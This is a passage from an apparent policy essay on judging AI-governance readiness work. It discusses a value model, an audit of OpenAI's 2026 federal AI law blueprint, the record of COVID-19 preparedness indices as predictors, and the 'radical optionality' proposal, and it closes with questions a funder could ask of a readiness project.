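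In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities they examined to be indispensable. If they are right, a government with 11 of the 12 might be little better off than one with none. The value model doesn't account for this because it values each project separately. A funder would have to ask which other capabilities are missing and whether anyone is working on them.

The results are much weaker than the method. The pilot rated only 13 capabilities, and all the ratings came from the research team, which also tried AI systems as raters. A full grid of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 pairs with up to five ratings each, so completing it once could take about 9,000 judgements.

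The choice of scenarios also affects the result. Even if every scenario counts equally, adding ten cyberattack scenarios would push cybersecurity capabilities up the list. Choosing the more severe scenario for each combination tilts the list towards extreme measures. The deployable gate assumes a competent government, but the government in office may not be competent. The paper leaves it to others to define triggers, which determine when to act.

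A nonprofit could still use a small version in an afternoon by writing down a dozen different crises, including some its staff find unlikely, and counting those in which anyone would want its product. Finding only one would be important evidence about f.

### Tests that don't need a crisis

One of the cheapest tests is to list everything a proposal needs in order to work. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026, and 16 days later the Institute for Security and Technology published a provision-by-provision markup by one researcher, Fatima Faisal Khan. Most commentators had asked why OpenAI wrote the blueprint. Khan asked what Congress would have to build before it could function, and found that a lot was missing:

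- The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the duty to test models, the protection of whistleblowers and the rules on liability all depend on it.
- Companies would have to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, which nobody has an agreed way to measure.
- Independent auditors would check the companies every year, but hardly any qualified auditors exist.
- Congress could cancel state laws immediately, while the federal system would take years to build, so for a time there might be neither.

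Khan also identified parts that Congress could enact quickly. AI companies already publish safety reports that could serve as a template, and Congress could copy the whistleblower protections in American financial laws. Some gaps had simple fixes. There are only about five leading developers, so government staff could perhaps assess them sooner than a new auditing industry could. If the government's testers missed a deadline, the law could give them a short extension instead of letting the company release its model.

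Any group with a draft could commission an audit like this, but it would show much less about whether policymakers would take up the draft. OpenAI's blueprint had gaps, but it also had a powerful sponsor, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders the week it came out. A group with a more complete draft might never get such a meeting.

Exercises come closer to testing whether people could use a draft under pressure. Chatham House recommends wargames and table-top exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions in an imagined crisis, partly so they can practise explaining an event to the public. The experts it interviewed thought highly of these exercises, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a measured improvement.

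A funder could use an exercise to estimate d. One team of former officials would get the blackout scenario, the nonprofit's draft law and two days to produce a bill. A similar team would get the same scenario and deadline but no draft. Experienced legislative lawyers would then judge the two bills without knowing which was which. If the second bill was about as good, the draft added little. The estimate would be imprecise with only a few teams, and the exercise would leave out pressure from lobbyists, but it would at least compare the draft with what a team could improvise.

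Groups are bad at seeing the faults in their own work, so they need hostile reviewers. They could pay lawyers who normally defend AI companies to find every way around a draft law, or pay engineers to try to cheat a monitoring device. A hostile reviewer might have noticed that the AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the break-in that prompted it. Governments have begun doing something similar. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's 2026 review of its emergency response covered all 23 national capabilities and, for the first time, included an attack by a "red team", people whose job is to find weaknesses. If hostile reviewers find no faults, the work may be good, or the reviewers may not have looked hard enough.

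Possible adopters' answers about whether they would use a piece of work are poor evidence of uptake when the answers don't commit them to anything. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on preparing governments for advanced AI, gives two examples. Almost nobody publicly opposes more testing of AI models, yet a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to create a federal testing programme had no serious chance of passing. And none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea of the Biden administration's proposed rule on reporting safety tests, but the new administration dropped it after Donald Trump revoked the order behind it.

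An official who spends an afternoon correcting a draft, or a company that lends two engineers to try out a device, gives better evidence of interest, though that interest may not last. Chatham House notes that whether governments act on a prepared agreement, or even a binding promise, still depends on political will during the crisis.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

COVID-19 was a large test of whether outsiders can score preparedness in advance. In October 2019 a group of health security organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, about two months before the disease appeared.

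*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither the index nor a similar World Health Organization evaluation was correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Some studies even found more deaths in countries with better scores. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the relationship changed over time in the major EU countries and Britain. Higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52), but with lower death rates by July 2021 (−0.55).

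*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven linked higher index scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no significant link. One study is in both of the first two groups because its result reversed during the pandemic.

Poor data explain some of this. A country with good laboratories detects more of its COVID-19 deaths and so looks worse than one that misses them. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After they corrected for missing data, age and income, a 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower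 in the first 100 days and about 10% lower at 300 days, though the 300-day result was borderline statistically significant. One author works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also corrected for missing data, but found no meaningful link between measures of preparedness and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, across 177 countries up to September 2021. Trust seemed to matter more. If trust itself reduced infections, raising people's trust in each other to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 40% of infections. Both papers used estimates from the same institute, so their results probably differ because they covered different periods and adjusted for different factors.

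The index seems to largely measure wealth and working institutions. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths in 59 countries with the number expected from earlier years. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. This could also be partly because a real link is harder to detect in smaller groups. The study used the index's 2021 edition, which came out after the pandemic began, so it isn't a clean test of prediction.

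Two of the index's six categories, early detection and "risk environment", had a significant link to excess deaths in 2021. Risk environment covers things like effective government and public trust, and has little to do with pandemic plans.

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) defends preparedness indices on the ground that they are meant to find gaps. A country needs laboratories and trained staff, but these are not enough if its leaders ignore them or the public doesn't trust the government. Countries can also hold each other to account for missing laboratories, but hardly for bad leaders.

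That defence is sensible and applies to AI too. Scoring an AI draft for completeness would help its authors find missing pieces, but the score would be weak evidence of whether a president would use the draft. Funders should be especially careful about paying for high scores, since the easiest way to earn one is to produce more documents.

The COVID-19 studies also show that conclusions depend heavily on when people measure the result and what they count. Anyone who hopes to learn from the next AI policy window should write down beforehand what would count as success and when they will check.

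### Capacity that is useful in many futures

If nobody can predict the crisis, governments could build the staff, information and legal powers that almost any response would need. Winter and Bullock call this strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while becoming able to regulate well if it proves necessary. Their case depends on four assumptions:

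- AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

The measures are fairly modest. They include confidential reports to the government, whistleblower protections, more testing, better security against theft of AI models, and a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the abandoned Biden rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

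They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature.

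In the value model, capacity like this has a high f, because testers and good information would help in most crises. It also has a high n, because a government can use it without a crisis. But d may be smaller, because well-informed officials still have to write the rule. Governments would have to adopt most of these measures now, so they are not strictly readiness work.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think expertise, testing, tracking of AI progress and international forums are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, while strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if it arrives soon. They also warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these preparations won't be finished in time.

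Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because it would have governments commit "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to keeping options open. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history easily justifies a measure, even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

But this argument justifies almost everything. If d is enormous, 0.05d is larger than any realistic cost, but so is the treaty draft's 0.0096d. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of the common claim that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. That claim can justify nearly any precaution, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two.

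Governments would also run out of experts and political capital long before they ran out of money. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in its markup that CAISI would have to create several new functions at once with the same few experts. A senator who uses political capital on whistleblower protection has less for an inspection deal.

Winter and Bullock reply to four other objections, including that officials who get new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that most of their measures only add information or staff, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic two months later partly supports their answer, because the department used a power it already had.

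Another objection is that flexible rules give unelected officials too much say. Winter and Bullock accept this tension, but think an unprepared government is more likely to do something really undemocratic, such as a rushed state takeover of AI development.

They are most worried that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents, so they don't recommend broader emergency powers. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US defence department misused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract. But the same powers could be essential in a real emergency, and they admit they have no complete solution. One partial remedy they suggest is to let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

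The last objection is that private organisations could oversee AI instead. The reply is that the leading proposals of this kind still need a competent government office to license the private overseers, and that companies can't force a reckless rival to obey a shared standard.

People who want a halt have a different objection, that waiting also uses up options. If AI becomes uncontrollable before the new institutions are ready, governments will no longer be able to choose a halt. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI is bad policy and has no realistic chance in the near future, but they argue that their own measures still deserve its supporters' backing. The argument seems mostly right, because a halt would also need inspectors and reliable information. It is less convincing if legislators assume that a reporting law has dealt with the problem.

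### Questions for a funder

A funder could put these questions to any readiness project, including one that promises general "capacity":

1. Who would use this, and what could that person do with it the next morning?
2. After which three quite different events would it be useful, and after which likely event would it be useless?
3. What would the adopter do without it, and how do you know?
4. What else has to exist before it works, and who is building that?
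5. Who has tried to break it, what did they find, and what did you change?
6. What has a possible adopter already given up for it, such as staff time or a public commitment?
7. Which part will go out of date first, and who will fix it?
8. If no window opens in the next five years, what will the money have bought?
9. What could happen in the next year that would persuade you to stop?
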